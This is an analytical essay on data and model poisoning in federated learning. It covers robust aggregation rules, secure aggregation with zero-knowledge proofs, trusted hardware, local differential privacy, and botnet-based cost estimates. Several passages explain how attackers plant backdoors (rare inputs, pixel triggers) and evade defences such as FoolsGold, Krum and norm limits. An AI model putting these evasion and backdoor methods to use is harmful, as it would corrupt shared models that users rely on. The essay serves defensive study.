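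Later tests mostly support the pessimists. The *SoK* comparison used handwritten digits to test seven attacks that corrupted training data, most of them backdoors. On average, the attacks succeeded on 77 percent of their targets under plain averaging and 76 percent under norm bounding. Panda and colleagues tested a larger pool of 100,000 simulated devices, with 100 per round and 2 percent of them hostile. The attackers all sent the same update, designed to make the model mislabel 500 chosen pictures. With norm bounding as the only defense, the attack succeeded on all 500.

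SparseFed, Panda and colleagues' own defence, adds a second step. After averaging the bounded updates, the server changes only the k parameters with the largest accumulated values and keeps the remaining values for later rounds. Attackers whose aims differ from everyone else's tend to need changes to parameters outside those k. This step cut the attack's success on CIFAR-10 pictures from 100 to under 5 percent. The researchers describe the loss of accuracy as small, but in one test without attackers, accuracy fell from 90 to 80 percent with k set to 1,000, the value they had chosen for that network, and to 87 percent with k set to 50,000. The filter could also delay what the model learns from Cornish speakers, whose text affects parameters that few other people need.

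### Looking for clients that are too alike

FoolsGold, a defence designed by Fung and colleagues, treats similar updates as suspicious rather than unusual ones. Honest people have different data, so their updates should differ, while fake clients serving one attacker pursue the same goal, so their updates should be alike. FoolsGold therefore would not penalise the only Cornish speaker in the pool for sending an unusual update.

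The server works out each client's weight in several steps.

1. It adds up each client's past updates to obtain a history vector.
2. It computes the cosine between every pair of histories, using mainly the parameters that matter most to the model's output, and records each client's highest similarity to any other, v.
3. If client j has a higher v than client i, it multiplies their similarity by vᵢ / vⱼ when judging i. This protects honest clients that happen to resemble a fake.
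4. It gives each client a weight of 1 minus its highest remaining similarity, then scales the weights so that the largest is 1.
5. It applies a function that pushes high weights to 1 and low ones to 0.

Suppose two fakes have a similarity of 0.98 to each other, and an honest client's closest match is one of the fakes, with a similarity of 0.3. Step 3 reduces the honest client's similarity to 0.3 × 0.3 / 0.98 = 0.09, so its weight is 0.91 and each fake's is 0.02. After the last two steps, the honest client has a weight of 1 and the fakes have 0. Adding more fakes like these doesn't help the attacker. In one experiment, FoolsGold withstood 990 fakes that joined ten honest clients.

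FoolsGold does worst against a single attacker, because it looks for clients whose updates resemble each other. Fung and colleagues suggest combining it with Multi-Krum for this case. An attacker with several clients can also deliberately make their updates look dissimilar. Suppose the attacker wants two fake clients to send (1, 0) each. One adds (0, 3) and the other subtracts it, so they send (1, 3) and (1, −3). The cosine similarity of these updates is (1 − 9) / 10 = −0.8, so they appear opposed, but their sum is still (2, 0).

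Adding noise to make fake clients' updates look less similar beat FoolsGold when the server compared all parameters of a digit classifier. It failed when the server compared only the most important tenth, because the noise had to go into parameters that mattered little. But when the server compared only the top 1 percent, honest clients' updates also began to look suspiciously similar. Fake clients can also limit poisoned updates to rounds when their update histories are dissimilar enough. An attacker that sends poison in a quarter of rounds needs about four times as many fake clients for the same influence, which may not be hard to get in an open pool.

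Honest users who resemble one another are a separate problem. Fung and colleagues found that FoolsGold still worked when all honest clients held similar data, because random variation in training made their updates differ. FoolsGold loses this advantage if the fake clients' updates vary more than the honest clients' do. Comparing updates is harder still with phones, because a round of 6,500 contains about 21 million pairs, some belonging to honest people who type much the same things, and most phones take part too rarely to build up a useful history.

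### Ten hospitals and ten fakes

*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* tests both premises on the same task, predicting which patients will die in hospital. Its ten honest clients were simulated hospitals, created by dividing up one hospital system's records, and all ten took part in each of 50 rounds. From round 10, fake hospitals joined and trained on real records with the outcomes reversed.

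The table shows the chance that the final model assigned a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived, averaged over three runs. Random guessing would score 0.5. Of the rules compared with the median, trimmed mean and Krum need a setting for the number of fakes, which the researchers set to the true number as far as each rule allowed.

| Defence | Five fakes | Ten fakes |
|---|---|---|
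| Plain averaging | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| Median | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| Krum | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Norm bounding | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| FoolsGold | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Identity gate | 0.87 | 0.87 |

When five of the 15 participants were fake, the median, trimmed mean and Krum resisted the attack. With ten fakes, the models trained with these three defences scored far below chance, which means that they had learned to rank patients backwards. The fakes made up only half of the group, but their updates agreed with one another more than the honest hospitals' updates did. Norm bounding made little difference because the fakes' updates were of ordinary length.

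FoolsGold worked in both cases because the fakes were so alike. It failed in the noise test mentioned earlier, in which five fakes sent a shared random vector and each added its own strong noise. This made the honest hospitals the more similar group, so FoolsGold reduced their weight. The fakes' share of the total weight rose from about a third at round 10 to all of it by round 26, and the score fell to 0.46. Krum withstood strong noise but failed when ten fakes sent identical vectors, which FoolsGold handled easily. An attacker who knows which rule the server uses can choose an attack that the rule handles poorly.

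The identity gate screens participants without examining what their updates contain. An authority such as a licensing board checks each hospital and signs a credential for it. In every round, the hospital registers a digital fingerprint of its update on a shared ledger, and the server combines only updates that match a registered fingerprint. The gate rejected all 15,785 attempts by fake participants to register an update during training. This result follows from the design, provided the authority is honest and careful. Ordinary certificates would keep fakes out equally well with less overhead, but the ledger also lets hospitals check whom the server admitted.

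The gate can't stop a genuine hospital from sending poisoned updates. When the two largest hospitals reversed their own outcomes with the gate in place, the score fell to 0.41 with plain averaging but stayed at 0.89 with the median. The gate kept the attackers in the minority, as the median requires.

Ten fakes made up half of this small consortium, but an attacker would need ten million to make up half of a pool with ten million honest phones. However, no licensing board vouches for phone owners, and their data vary more than hospital records do, so neither the admission check nor the median is easy to apply to phones.

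### Infected phones that work alone

XFED, the attack that Mouri and colleagues published in April 2026, tests the rules in a larger pool. The malware on each infected phone works out the honest update, u, and then sends

u − μ u / ‖u‖

Each infected phone shifts its update against the honest direction by a distance μ. For example, if the honest update u is 1.0 and μ is 1.5, the phone sends −0.5. Each phone sets μ based on how much the shared model has changed in recent rounds, assuming that honest updates differ from one another by about that much. The infected phones don't communicate, so the attacker doesn't need to run a botnet that a firewall might detect.

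Mouri and colleagues simulated 10,000 clients that trained a classifier of shopping records for 500 rounds. 20 percent of the clients were hostile, and the server sampled 1 percent of the pool each round. The table compares the accuracy lost, in percentage points, with the loss when 100 clients all took part in every round.

| Aggregation rule | Accuracy without attack | Loss with 10,000 clients, 1% sampled | Loss with 100 clients, all taking part |
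|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 75 | 71 | 68 |
| Median | 72 | 45 | 36 |
| Trimmed mean | 74 | 61 | 43 |
| Multi-Krum | 75 | 40 | 17 |
| FoolsGold | 74 | 11 | 56 |
| FLTrust | 74 | 3 | 9 |

The accuracy column refers to the larger pool. PoisonedFL, which uses fake clients instead, did similar damage in that pool under the median, trimmed mean and Multi-Krum. FLTrust probably worked well because XFED pushes against the honest direction, and FLTrust gives no weight to an update that points away from the server's own.

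Sampling seems to have made the attack stronger against the median, trimmed mean and Multi-Krum. Mouri and colleagues attribute the differences to the changing number of attackers, and mention that some rounds may have none. But with 100 places per round and a 20 percent share of attackers, the chance of that is about one in five billion. Rounds with more attackers than the operator planned for are a likelier explanation. If the operator plans for 20, about 44 percent of rounds will contain more, whereas the smaller group always contained exactly 20.

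The attack's assumptions limit how far this applies to phones. Infected phones are easier to run without a botnet, but the attacker still has to infect a fifth of the pool. The simulated clients also held similar data, so the test did not cover unusual honest clients such as speakers of a rare language. XFED also assumes that every client receives the shared model in every round, whereas in Google's 2019 system only the selected phones downloaded it. If 1 percent of phones were sampled each round, an infected phone would receive the model about five times in 500 rounds, usually many rounds apart, and could not measure the round-to-round changes that XFED uses to set μ.

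## Checking updates that the server is not allowed to see

Most of the rules in the last section require the server to read each client's update. Secure aggregation prevents this because an update can reveal what someone typed, but it also hides the attacker's updates.

### Masks that cancel

Suppose phones A, B and C train a one-parameter model and their updates are 1, 1 and −9. The phones and the server keep only the remainder after dividing by 100, and the server treats a total above 50 as negative, so 91 means −9. Before the round, each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number: 37 for A and B, 52 for A and C, and 81 for B and C. One phone in each pair adds the number to its update and the other subtracts it.

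| Phone | Update | Mask | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 37 + 52 = 89 | 90 |
| B | 1 | −37 + 81 = 44 | 45 |
| C | −9 | −52 − 81 = −133, which leaves 67 | 58 |

The server adds the messages to get 193, keeps the last two digits, 93, and reads them as −7, which is the correct total. But C's message looks no stranger than the others. If A and C had agreed on 62 instead of 52, the same three messages would have resulted from an update of −9 from A and 1 from C. They could also have come from three ordinary updates of −2, −2 and −3.

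If a phone drops out, its masks no longer cancel. The phones therefore give one another pieces of their secrets in advance, so that the server can reconstruct the missing masks. An attacker can also use its mask to change the sum. If C uses a mask of 77 instead of 67, the total rises by 10, whatever its update was. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) point out in *RoFL* that the original protocol guarantees privacy against such clients but not a correct sum.

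### Rules that need only a limit

Whether a defence can work with hidden updates depends on what the server has to calculate.

| Rule | What the server needs besides the sum |
|---|---|
| Plain averaging | Nothing |
| Norm bounding | Assurance that each update is within the limit |
| SparseFed | The same assurance, since its second step works on the sum |
| Median and trimmed mean | The order of the clients' values for each parameter |
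| Krum, Multi-Krum, FLAME and FoolsGold | Comparisons between clients' updates |
| FLTrust | The direction and length of each update |
| FLDetector | Each client's past updates |

A client can show on its own that its update is short enough, but showing that it is close to the median requires the other clients to take part. Secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result without revealing their inputs to one another, could in principle run any of these rules. Lycklama and colleagues consider it too resource-intensive to be practical if all the clients have to take part.

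*SLVR* (2025) gives the work to a group of computing parties instead. They calculate the length of every hidden update and reject those longer than a multiple of the median. They also test each client's model on other clients' data and compare its accuracy with that of the previous shared model. This accuracy test can catch a harmful update of ordinary length, but it probably wouldn't catch a backdoor triggered by a phrase that isn't in anyone's test data.

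### Proving that a hidden update is short

With a zero-knowledge proof, a client can convince the server that a statement about its update is true without revealing anything else. The client first commits to its update. For each number w, it picks a random number r and sends

g^w × h^r

where g and h are public and the arithmetic again uses remainders, this time of very large numbers. The random r hides w, and the client can't later pretend that it committed to a different number. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their contents, so the server can work with totals without opening anything.

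The client must then prove that the committed numbers are small enough. *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) uses Lagrange's theorem that every non-negative whole number is the sum of four squares. Suppose the update is (2, −1, 1) and its squared length may be at most 20. Its squared length is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, which leaves a gap of 14 = 9 + 4 + 1 + 0. The client also commits to 3, 2, 1 and 0, then proves that the squares of all seven hidden numbers add up to 20. A client whose update contains −9 can't do this, because its squared length is at least 81 and squares can't add up to a negative gap.

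A client could still cheat, however, because the arithmetic keeps only remainders. If the divisor were 100, a gap of −61 would be the same as 39, which is a sum of four squares (36 + 1 + 1 + 1). The client must also prove that none of its numbers is large enough for the squares to wrap around. A rough proof is enough because the real divisor is more than 250 bits long.

The server can check the equation with one proof that covers all the numbers. In each step, the server issues a random challenge, which the client uses to fold its list of hidden numbers into one half as long. After 16 steps, a list of 65,536 numbers has shrunk to one, and a client that lied at the start has almost no chance of passing. In practice, the client derives the challenges from a hash of its own messages, so it can send the whole proof at once. The client also proves that its masked message contains the update it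 committed to.

The server still has to choose the limit without seeing any updates. Lycklama and colleagues let each client report the length of its update, which reveals little, and set the limit at 1.5 times the median report. Clients don't have to prove that their reports are true, because a dishonest minority can't push the median outside the range of honest reports. The limit also falls as honest updates shrink late in training, so hostile clients gain less from the imbalance that Mozaffari and colleagues found with fixed limits.

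### What the proofs cost

Unlike RoFL and ACORN, *EIFFeL* (2021) has each client split its update into secret shares and distribute them among the other clients, who check the update together under the server's supervision. The table uses the figures that Bell and colleagues quote for RoFL and EIFFeL.

| | RoFL | EIFFeL | ACORN |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can check | Length or largest entry | Any test the operator specifies | Length or largest entry |
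| Data sent by each client | 51 MB for 262,000 parameters | 94 MB for 10,000 parameters | 0.8 MB for 262,000 parameters |
| Largest setting quoted | 262,000 parameters | 10,000 parameters, 100 clients | 1.05 million parameters, 500 clients |

EIFFeL is the most flexible, but the data each client sends grows with the square of the number of clients. Bell and colleagues estimate that with 1,000 clients and 262,000 parameters, each client would send 240 gigabytes. RoFL needs a separate commitment for every parameter, while ACORN uses a 32-byte commitment for the whole update.

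ACORN's burden on clients is mostly computing time. A laptop needed 76 seconds for 262,000 parameters and almost five minutes for 1.05 million, and a recent phone took about three times as long. At that rate, Google's keyboard model of 1.4 million parameters would take a phone about 20 minutes per round, far longer than a whole round took in 2019. The relative burden is smaller when training is slow. The proof raised the laptop's time per round from 285 to 520 seconds for a text model with 818,000 parameters, and from 0.9 to 19 seconds for an image model with 62,000.

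### When one cheat can stop a round

The version of ACORN that was measured detects cheating but then has to abandon the round. This would be a serious weakness in an open pool, because an attacker could halt every round that included one of its clients just by sending an invalid proof.

A second version, ACORN-robust, identifies cheating clients and removes their contributions, but Bell and colleagues did not benchmark it. Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Armadillo* that ACORN-robust would typically need 9 to 13 exchanges between server and clients for each sum. More phones drop out during a longer protocol. If 1 percent drop out at each exchange, about a fifth are gone after 20 exchanges, and the protocol may fail even if nobody cheats.

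Armadillo needs three exchanges. Each client encrypts its update with a short key and splits the key among a committee of 512 clients. The server adds up the encrypted updates and, with the committee's help, reconstructs the sum of the keys, which decrypts only the sum of the updates. Clients prove that they followed each step, and the server drops those whose proofs fail. For a model of about 16,000 parameters, the largest size tested, a client needed about 15 seconds on a current Apple processor and sent 660 kilobytes.

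These settings assume that at most 5 percent of clients are hostile and at most 5 percent drop out. Dropout in Google's 2019 system was higher, although a server can lower the rate by waiting longer. The limit on hostile clients is harder to guarantee if an attacker can easily enrol fake clients.

A valid proof also doesn't stop a client from contributing twice. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) suggests group signatures for this problem, which also affected AnoFel. A group signature shows that an approved member sent the update without revealing which member, but two signatures from the same member in one round can be recognised as such. Clients in this system scale their updates to a length of 1 and prove that they did so. They commit to every parameter separately, as in RoFL, where this made the messages so large.

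### A valid proof of a hostile update

All these length proofs show only that an update is within the length limit. The client may still have trained on false data or made up the update. Lycklama and colleagues tested attackers who knew the limit and stayed within it, so each of their updates would have had a valid proof.

One hostile client took part in every round, alongside 29 honest ones for handwritten digits or 39 for CIFAR-10 pictures. When it tried to make the model misread ordinary 7s as 1s, or green cars as birds, the backdoor worked less than 10 percent of the time. But when it chose rare inputs, the limit only slowed it down. A backdoor for 7s written in the European style worked half the time after 75 rounds, and one for aeroplanes in Southwest Airlines colours did so after 500 rounds. In a fleet of phones, an attacker would need many clients to have one in every round.

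Attackers can also create rare inputs themselves. Lycklama and colleagues did this by adding a small pattern of pixels to ordinary pictures, which made the attack work much better.

### Moving the training away from the client

An operator can avoid such proofs by having trusted hardware process the updates or data. Eichner, Ramage and colleagues described Google's design in *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) and extended it in March 2025 to cover training on the server.

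1. A program called the ledger starts in a trusted execution environment and creates encryption keys.
2. A phone downloads the ledger's public key, evidence of the code it is running, and an access policy. The policy lists the programs that may process the phone's data and how many times each may do so.
3. If the evidence and policy are acceptable, the phone encrypts its contribution and uploads it.
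4. A processing program in another trusted environment asks the ledger for the decryption key. The ledger checks the program against the policy and records the use.
5. Only a final result with the promised privacy protection leaves the trusted environments unencrypted.

In step 3, the phone can contribute an update it has computed. A hostile client can still choose its update, but the program that combines the updates can read each one. In principle, it could run the median or Krum without showing anything to Google's staff. But a rule that compares users would have to be part of the published code and have its own privacy analysis, because the system's privacy argument requires any secret code to handle one user's data at a time.

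In the version added in 2025, clients contribute training data, as in Google's current keyboard system, so a client can corrupt its data but can't choose its update. The phone verifies the server's code, but the server gets no comparable proof from the phone. Eichner and colleagues explain that suitable hardware isn't widely available on phones and that the code has to run inside apps made by others. The limit on repeat contributions also relies on a log kept by the phone. A tampered client could ignore this log, just as it could ignore the timer in Google's older system.

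Marx, Schneider and colleagues (2026) impose a similar restriction without trusted hardware. In *WW-FL*, each client splits its training data into random-looking shares and sends them to different servers. For example, it could split a 5 into 62 and 43, which add up to 105 and leave a remainder of 5 when divided by 100. Neither share reveals anything on its own. The servers train a model on the shares through multi-party computation, and a second group of servers combines the models from many such clusters. Clients never see the model or send updates, so malicious clients can attack only by poisoning their training data.

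A police force, a court and a company could run the servers, for example, if people trust them not to pool their shares. Google's design instead relies on trust in the processor's maker, and it doesn't yet protect against physical attacks on the hardware or known kinds of processor flaws. WW-FL is much slower than ordinary training. On rented servers with graphics cards, one round of training a small digit classifier took just under five minutes for a cluster with ten clients. WW-FL's prototype also assumes that the servers follow the protocol.

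| Design | What a hostile client can choose | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation alone | Any update | Google's keyboard and Android text selection, as of 2024 |
| Secure aggregation with length proofs | Any update within the limit | Research prototypes |
| Secure aggregation with masks handled by trusted hardware | Any update | Meta's Papaya |
| Trusted hardware decrypts and combines updates | Any update the program accepts | Proposed by Google in 2024 |
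| Trusted hardware trains on uploads | Any data | Google's current keyboard training |
| Multi-party computation trains on shares | Any data | Research prototype |

In 2024, Daly and colleagues confirmed Google's two uses of secure aggregation. According to Eichner and colleagues, phones in Papaya hide their updates with random masks and give the trusted hardware only the encrypted seeds of those masks, so the hardware doesn't inspect individual updates. Most of ACORN's developers worked at Google, but Google's newer keyboard system relies on trusted hardware rather than proofs by clients.

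### Fake clients run by the operator

So far, "Sybil attack" has meant a contributor creating fake clients to poison the model. In research on secure aggregation, it can also mean a dishonest operator creating them to spy on a real client.

In the masking example, suppose the operator secretly runs A and B and has both send 0. The masks still cancel and the protocol works as designed, but the total is exactly C's update. With 300 clients, the operator would need 299 fakes, which it could add with almost no effort because it decides which clients take part.

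Secure aggregation protects users only if enough of the other participants are real and don't cooperate with the server. A phone can't check this in an anonymous pool. Proofs that an update's length is within a limit don't help, because a fake participant can send an update of zero and pass.

An operator guarding against fake contributors needs evidence about the phones, such as attestation, while a phone guarding against a spying operator needs evidence about the server or the other participants. In Google's design, the phone can check that the approved program will limit each contribution and add enough noise to hide one person, even if everyone else in the group is fake. This privacy guarantee does not stop 10,000 fake phones from uploading the same false sentence.

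### Noise added on the phone

A phone can also protect its data from the operator by adding random noise to its update before sending it. This is local differential privacy if the noise is strong enough to hide the phone's data even from someone who sees that one message. The parameter ε (epsilon) measures the strength of the privacy guarantee, and a smaller ε means more noise and stronger privacy. To train Android's text selection, Google has used a weaker variant in which each phone adds a little noise and secure aggregation hides the individual messages.

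Adding noise to updates on the phone makes hostile ones harder to spot. Suppose honest phones have an update of 1 and add noise with a standard deviation of 5. Averaging over a round of 6,500 phones reduces the error from the noise to about 0.06. But about 148 honest phones would send a value below −9, so a hostile −9 would no longer stand out.

Adding noise on the phone also weakens length limits. If a model has one million parameters and a phone adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each, the noise alone has a length of about 10. To accept honest updates, the server must then set its limit above 10, even if each phone first shortens its real update to 1.5. A tampered client can leave out the noise and send an update in one direction that is nearly seven times as long as an honest update before noise.

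Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested three such systems in *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*. In one of them, LDP-FL, a client can report only one of two values for each parameter, high or low. This rules out extreme values, but an honest client must sometimes report the wrong one to protect its privacy. Even if its true value is as high as the system allows, it reports "high" with a probability of only

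e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

At ε = 0.75, an honest client reports its true value 68 percent of the time. The other 32 percent of its reports are false and cancel out part of that, so on average it contributes 0.36 of a vote. A hostile client that always reports "high" contributes a full vote, as much as about 2.8 honest clients. That number falls to 1.2 at ε = 2.5 and rises to 20 at ε = 0.1.

The experiments match this calculation. Wang and colleagues found that all three systems became more vulnerable as the noise increased. At ε = 0.75, an attacker with 5 to 10 percent of the clients could severely damage the other two systems, even when the server used Multi-Krum or trimmed mean. Part of this vulnerability came from the noise, which left the models close to failure. Without an attack, LDP-FL trained successfully at ε = 0.674 but collapsed at 0.673.

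Attacks were often stronger when hostile clients skipped the protections of limiting their updates and adding noise. In one test on CIFAR-10, with no robust aggregation, two of the 20 clients were hostile and trained in the wrong direction. The model's error rose from 37 to 61 percent when they kept both protections, and to 90 percent, the same as guessing, when they skipped both. With Multi-Krum, skipping protections could weaken the attack instead. On clothing pictures with three hostile clients, the attack raised the error from 22 to 31 percent if those clients added noise, but had almost no effect if they didn't, presumably because their updates were then too far from the rest.

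These systems had only 20 clients, and the same noise would harm the model much less in a phone fleet, where it would be averaged over far more clients. The strongest attacks on Multi-Krum and trimmed mean also assumed that the attacker could intercept every honest client's report, which encrypted connections should prevent.

Noise can also help the defender. According to Wang and colleagues, Naseri and colleagues showed in 2022 that differential privacy can reduce backdoors whether the phones or the server add the noise. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' own result, because they studied attackers who wanted to ruin the model, and noise already makes training harder. A backdoor on a rare input requires the model to memorise unusual examples, which noise tends to prevent. Lycklama and colleagues expect noise to help against such backdoors for the same reason, but to make the model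 somewhat less accurate and less fair. It would serve the Cornish speaker less well, for example, because it would also learn less from genuine rare text.

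## The argument that large deployments are already robust

According to *Back to the Drawing Board* by Shejwalkar and colleagues, most earlier studies of untargeted attacks simulated 50 to 100 clients, had all of them take part in every round and gave the attacker 20 to 50 percent of them. A phone fleet has millions of clients, and taking over a fifth of them would be very hard. The paper therefore argues that large deployments are already highly robust, even with simple defences.

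Two of the four authors, Peter Kairouz and Daniel Ramage, worked at Google. Ramage had helped write the 2019 description of Google's system, and Kairouz the 2019 survey of the field, so they knew how such deployments work. Google also had an interest in the conclusion.

The argument has three premises.

1. Taking over devices is expensive, so an attacker can realistically control at most 0.1 percent of clients for data poisoning and 0.01 percent for model poisoning.
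2. The operator's admission checks keep out fake clients.
3. At such small shares, cheap defences like norm bounding prevent any serious loss of accuracy, and even plain averaging holds up.

The experiments support the claim about norm bounding fairly well for untargeted attacks. The claims about cost and fake clients have much less evidence.

### The experiments

Data from real phones is private, so Shejwalkar and colleagues used three public datasets and divided them unevenly among simulated clients. One of the datasets, FEMNIST, contains the handwriting of 3,400 people, and the researchers split each person's data into ten parts to get a larger pool of clients.

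| | FEMNIST | CIFAR-10 | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Handwritten characters, 62 classes | Photographs, 10 classes | Shoppers' records, 100 classes |
| Clients | 34,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Clients per round | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Rounds | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 0.1% of the clients | 34 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.01% of the clients | 3.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

In the data poisoning attacks, hostile clients mislabeled their examples and then trained normally. They could also use far more data than honest clients. On CIFAR-10, each hostile client trained on 50,000 mislabeled examples, while an honest client had about 50 examples.

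In the model poisoning attacks, hostile clients trained the model to increase its error, then scaled the update to do as much damage as possible under the aggregation rule. Plain averaging does not limit the size of an update, so they multiplied it by a number such as 10²⁰.

The table shows the accuracy under plain averaging, in percent.

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% share | Model poisoning, 0.01% share |
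|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

With norm bounding, Multi-Krum or trimmed mean, no attack at these shares reduced accuracy by more than about one point. When the attacker controlled 1 percent of the clients, most losses were still under one point. Shejwalkar and colleagues also ran a longer test of 5,000 rounds, in which 0.1 percent of clients sent poisoned updates. Accuracy did not fall with Multi-Krum or trimmed mean, and fell by less than five points with norm bounding.

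Multi-Krum and trimmed mean had an unrealistic advantage, because the server knew how many hostile clients were in each round. Norm bounding doesn't need that number, and the attackers knew the norm limit, so its result is the most informative of the three. It also needs the least computation. In a round of 5,000 clients, Multi-Krum has to compare about 12.5 million pairs of updates, while norm bounding only measures the length of each update.

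Another simple defence is to cap the number of examples that a client may train on. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 100 times the average for honest clients a realistic maximum for an attacker. With that much false data, their data poisoning had a negligible effect under the robust aggregation rules when the share of compromised clients was realistic.

### The result for plain averaging

The figures in the table come from the paper's introduction, and the results section contradicts them. In the results section, data poisoning lowers accuracy on FEMNIST by about five points and model poisoning lowers it by about two, while the table gives two and ten. The description of the set-up also gives a different accuracy for Purchase without an attack, 81.2 percent. The version that Shejwalkar and colleagues presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2022 has the same discrepancies.

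The difference matters because they argue that a fall from 85 percent to between 78 and 82 percent would be significant for a real service and could help its competitors. By that standard, a loss of two points is tolerable, but most people would not call a system robust if it lost nine or ten.

The way they measure damage also makes plain averaging look more robust than it is. They explain that a single hugely enlarged update ruins the shared model as soon as the server selects the client that sends it, but they score each run by the highest accuracy the model reaches. A model that reached 80 percent accuracy in round 200 and was useless from round 201 onwards would apparently still score 80 percent. An operator that tested every version could go back to the one from round 200, but it couldn't train further without stopping the attacker.

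Sampling few clients per round also delayed the attack. If the attacker controls 0.01 percent of the client pool, its first update arrives after an average of about 200 rounds when the server samples 50 clients per round, and about 400 when it samples 25. By then the model has learned a good deal. With the 6,500 clients per round of Google's later keyboard training, the average wait would be only about two rounds. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that larger rounds strengthen this attack.

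The experiments suggest that a phone fleet with norm bounding can resist untargeted attacks at these shares, but they don't show that plain averaging would protect a real fleet. The norm-bounding result is more relevant because Google already limited the size of contributions when it trained keyboard models with differential privacy.

### A tenth of a client

Controlling 0.01 percent of the clients would mean controlling a tenth of a client in the CIFAR-10 pool and half a client in the Purchase pool, which is impossible. Shejwalkar and colleagues don't explain how they simulated these shares. Shejwalkar doesn't explain it either when describing the same experiments in a later doctoral thesis, *Quantifying and Enhancing the Security of Federated Learning* (2023).

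If they rounded the number of attackers down, the CIFAR-10 and Purchase runs had no attacker at all, which doesn't fit the reported accuracy losses of about four and nine points. If they rounded up, the CIFAR-10 attacker controlled one client in 1,000, ten times the stated share. The server would have selected that client about once every 40 rounds, and its first update would have ended training so early that a best accuracy of 82.9 percent seems unlikely.

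They may instead have given each place in a round a 0.01 percent chance of being hostile. This fits the results best. It would put an average of 2.5 hostile updates in a CIFAR-10 or FEMNIST run and 1.25 in a Purchase run. The outcome would then depend heavily on luck, because about 8 percent of CIFAR-10 runs and 29 percent of Purchase runs would contain no hostile update, while in others the first might arrive in round 10 and ruin the rest of the run.

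The tests at a 1 percent share don't have this problem, because that share amounts to 10, 50 and 340 clients. They are better evidence for norm bounding than the tests at the supposedly realistic shares.

### What it costs to control devices

The limits of 0.1 and 0.01 percent are expert estimates, not measurements. Shejwalkar and colleagues based them on earlier surveys and on discussions among specialists, including at a Google workshop in 2020. The limit is lower for model poisoning because the attacker has to break into each device, whereas data poisoning only requires control of the data that the device trains on.

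According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, an attacker could obtain devices by buying them for about $25 each and removing their software restrictions, by renting an existing botnet, or by building a new one with malicious code hidden in a popular app. The attacker would then have to evade Google's malware scans and attestation checks, and would need skilled engineers to keep the tampered training code working as the real app changed. The researchers point out that engineers with so much access to people's phones could make money more directly by stealing passwords or faking clicks on advertisements.

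This is a reasonable argument that attacks are expensive, but a given budget buys a fixed number of devices, so the share of the pool an attacker controls depends on the pool's size. The table applies the $25 price to three pools of different sizes.

| Genuine devices in the pool | Cost of 0.01% | Cost of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 830,000 (Gboard's estimated pool for Portugal) | $2,075 | $20,750 |
| 10 million | $25,000 | $250,000 |
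| 1 billion | $2.5 million | $25 million |

An attacker who could afford 100,000 devices could control 0.01 percent of a billion-device pool or about 11 percent of the Portuguese pool, so no single percentage can be the realistic maximum for both. The engineers' pay would add to the attacker's costs, but it hardly depends on the number of devices, so it deters small attackers more than large ones.

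Botnets lower the cost of controlling many devices because other people pay for them. BADBOX 2.0, a network of infected Android devices that included many cheap TV boxes, had reached more than 10 million devices by April 2025, according to a Google estimate reported in CyberSec24's *BADBOX Malware Returns on Cheap Android Streaming Devices* (2026). Defenders cut more than 500,000 of the devices off from the servers that controlled them, but the malware returned. HUMAN Security's *Satori Threat Intelligence Disruption* calls its successor, BADBOX 3.0, the largest advertising fraud ever disclosed. At its peak, BADBOX 3.0 sent about 40 billion fraudulent requests a day.

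Some attackers even sell the devices at a profit. In November 2026, Google's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) named the manufacturer Videostrong as the developer and operator of a botnet that Google and its partners had just dismantled. Arntz (2026), in *A hidden backdoor put 1.3 million set-top boxes to work for criminals*, reported that Videostrong had put a backdoor (a hidden way into the device) in more than 1.3 million set-top boxes and sold criminals access to them. A year earlier, Krebs (2025), in *Is Your Android TV Streaming Box Part of a Botnet?*, described streaming boxes that large American retailers were selling for about $400. Security experts warned that the software these boxes required made the buyer's home network relay strangers' traffic.

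The estimates could still be right despite these botnets. Mozaffari and colleagues assumed that one hijacked device in a hundred has the app the attacker wants. At that rate, BADBOX 2.0 would have provided 100,000 usable clients, or 0.01 percent of a billion. If one device in ten had the app, the share would have been 0.1 percent.

The criminals' choice of advertising fraud also supports the point about more profitable uses. But a government that wanted to influence keyboard suggestions wouldn't care that fraud pays better, and the Videostrong case suggests that it might be able to rent the devices from someone motivated by profit.

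### Whether infected devices could pass attestation

A botnet can poison a model only if the training server accepts its devices. BADBOX 3.0 infects phones, tablets and TV boxes built on the Android Open Source Project, according to ThreatRoundup's (2026) summary of HUMAN Security's findings. Manufacturers can use this free version of Android without Google's approval. Devices without Google's apps lack an attestation certificate from Google, so a server that requires one would presumably reject most of the botnet.

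TV boxes would also be an odd place to train a phone keyboard model. Otherwise, they suit the conditions for training in Google's 2019 system well, since they are always plugged in, often idle and usually on a home network.

The Videostrong boxes are a harder case because some may have carried genuine attestation keys. The company was a Google partner, according to Hawkins (2026) in *Google Bans Partner After 1.3 Million Android TV Boxes Found Infected*. The backdoor was in the firmware, the built-in software a device needs to run. TechSpot's *Cheap Android TV boxes came with malware* (2026) reports that the backdoor affected several Videostrong models as well as boxes that other companies sold under their own names.

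Attestation can show that a device started the software its maker approved. That doesn't help if the maker put the backdoor there, because the approved software is then infected. It is unclear whether any of the 1.3 million boxes would have passed a server's check. If all of them had passed and run the right app, they would have made up 0.13 percent of a pool of a billion devices, 13 times the supposed maximum for model poisoning.

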